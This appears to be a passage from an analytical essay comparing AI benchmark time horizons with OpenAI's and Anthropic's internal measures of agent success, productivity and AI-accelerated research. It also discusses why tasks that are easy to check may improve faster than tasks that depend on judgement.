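The third objection is that some requests are impossible. A benchmark designer can remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher often can't know in advance that an idea won't work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β = 1, that cuts the 80% horizon by 75% and the 50% horizon by 30%. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

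OpenAI and METR may also measure human time differently. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that when METR compared its own engineers with hired contractors on jobs from METR's code, the engineers, who maintained that code, were 5 to 18 times as fast. If OpenAI's task lengths are for staff who know the project and METR's are for newcomers, adjusting for this shrinks a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. Combined with a moderate share of impossible requests, this could account for the whole gap.

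### Whether the gap is growing

In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI explained how it measures success. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task ended, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would need to complete it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures, for which OpenAI updated its method. They show how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The last two rows come from applying METR's curve to these figures, as if every task in a group had the length at the group's middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

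| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its recent figure of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. The same four percentages therefore support both the view that progress on real work is keeping up with benchmarks and the view that it has nearly stalled.

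The two horizons differ because agents improved most on the longest tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. This flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon, which METR warns can happen on its own tasks.

The 80% horizon is also far less certain, because it lies well outside the range of these tasks. If October's figure had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 26 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.6 hours. Naam's estimate may use more of OpenAI's data than these two groups, so this calculation can't refute it. But four months of growth at 80% success is weak evidence that performance on real work is falling further behind performance on benchmarks.

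Changes in what people ask agents to do make the rate even harder to measure. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. With one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, it would fall to 36%, even if the agents hadn't changed. For this reason, OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

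Witkin argues that METR's human times could distort the growth rate on the benchmark side too, since experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. The effect is probably limited. METR's measured time horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, or 4.8 doublings. If the contractors took 5 times as long as experts would on one-hour tasks and 18 times as long on 27-hour tasks, correcting for this would remove 1.8 doublings, and the horizon would still double about every seven months.

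Agents can also be useful despite low success rates. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so more than twice as many of these tasks succeeded as agents finished alone. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated research intern, able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI defines such an intern as working under human direction.

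The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, at list prices. Some of that rise came from more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents.

### Work that depends on judgement

OpenAI's figures cover mostly technical tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that a program can't easily mark. METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

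This is good evidence of a lower level of capability, but a score of zero can't show how fast models are improving. A design might go from hopeless to nearly useful over several generations of models and still fail every time. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at the hard-to-score tasks.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, collects evidence on how fast models improve at tasks that are hard to verify. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. His main example is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the benchmark compares their scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they would match the experts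 in the first half of 2028.

He also cites a benchmark of realistic legal work from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5.4 completed none of its tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Progress sped up around the start of 2026 on a test of research taste, in which models design experiments to improve a result, such as a small model's performance on a particular task. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power.

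These examples are evidence that models are improving outside mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence that judgement is improving in general, because each test makes judgement easy to check. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a computer can measure in seconds how closely a model agrees with them, and a developer can use the scores to train models or choose between them. The gains might not carry over to kinds of argument that no expert has scored.

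Sales figures avoid this problem because customers don't follow a scoring rule. Todd reports that in 2026 about 20% of books were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books brought in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On those figures, each earned on average less than half as much as other books. Part of this fast growth could come from the low cost of producing books with AI.

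### Code that maintainers would accept

Software is a middle case because automated tests can check whether code works but not whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The older Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, which grades code with tests. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the difference is only a rough sign of how much maintainers' standards matter.

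FrontierCode 2.0 appeared only in October, too recently to show whether code quality is improving more slowly than test scores. If quality were improving more slowly, maintainers would be accepting a falling share of the solutions that pass the tests. If they kept accepting half of those solutions while the pass rate rose from 40% to 80%, the acceptable share of all solutions would double too, from 20% to 40%, although the gain in percentage points would be smaller.

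### From slower programmers to faster ones

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR compared how long experienced open-source developers took to do real programming work with and without AI tools. The tools of early 2025 made them 19% slower, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons as Core AI Capability Metric*, a summary of METR's work. The record on SWE-bench Verified was already about 64% that April, so a high benchmark score didn't guarantee that a model would save an expert time.

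METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts the measured size of the effect. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain jobs, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Leaving out those jobs makes AI look less useful than it is. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much work they get done.

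Surveys avoid that difficulty but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to think these answers are too high.

A rise from 1.3 to 2 looks small beside a time horizon that went from about 1 hour to about 12 in nearly the same period. But the two numbers can't be compared directly. If AI speeds up half of a job by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by

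1/(0.5 + 0.5/s)

Suppose AI does half of a job s times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed. When s is 2, the whole job is 1.3 times as fast. When s is 20, it is 1.9 times as fast, and no value of s can bring it above 2. A tenfold improvement in AI's speed on its half can therefore produce a modest gain in total output. Productivity can grow slowly even while AI improves rapidly at the tasks people hand over, as long as they still have to do the rest themselves.

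### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic provides the main evidence for a large effect. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

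According to Mowshowitz, METR later attributed most of the company's recent doubling in pace to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. These findings would be hard to explain if agents were useful only on benchmarks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the finding with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it may soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times extends both below and above the threshold.

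The assessment is not fully independent of benchmarks, because part of its evidence for faster progress comes from the ECI, which would also show an acceleration if Anthropic had only become better at raising benchmark scores.

Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because the company got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than because AI was helping with its research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's change of pace was similar, and each company sped up once. Reasoning training therefore fits the public scores at least as well as help from AI does.

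METR had access to internal evidence that might decide between these explanations, but outsiders can't check it, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's expert testimony in favour of a real effect. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions.

### Why checkable work may improve faster

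When a computer can check the answers to a task, developers can train a model on it with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each of a huge number of attempts. They can also compare versions of the model much more precisely.

The breeders' formula shows how much the second advantage matters. Suppose a developer compares 20 variants that succeed about half the time, with a standard deviation of 2 points in true ability. If a program can check 10,000 answers from each variant, the standard error is half a point, the correlation between score and ability is 0.97, and choosing the top scorer gives an expected gain of 3.6 points. If experts have to read the answers and have time for only 10 per variant, the standard error is 16 points, the correlation falls to 0.13, and the expected gain is 0.5 points.

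Some results take so long to arrive that even a large team of experts wouldn't help. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for a year whether it was a good one, and by then the developer has released several more models.

Developers can use an AI judge in place of the experts, which makes scoring cheap again. But if the judge has consistent biases, scoring more answers won't remove them, and selection will favour models whose answers fit those biases. METR found that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so AI judges may be least reliable on the tasks where developers most need them.

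Todd accepts that such tasks are harder to improve on, but says that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked. He argues that the usual methods still work, only more slowly, and that some skill carries over from tasks that are easy to check. He estimates that the harder tasks are a couple of years behind. If both horizons doubled every four months, a ratio of 33 between them would mean a similar delay, of about 20 months.

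Checkability also doesn't fully explain why agents do better on some tasks than others. Code for running and serving models is fairly easy to test, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded alone on only a quarter of these tasks. They succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs, which takes some judgement about what counts as a problem. The length of the tasks and the background knowledge they require may matter just as much.

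Models are clearly still weaker at judgement and at writing code that maintainers want than at passing automatic tests. There is much less evidence that they are also improving more slowly at real work, because hardly anyone has measured the same real tasks over several model generations. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their own development. Each company could keep a fixed, private sample of old staff requests and run every new model on it, which would measure improvement at real work far better than the success rate on whatever staff delegate that month.
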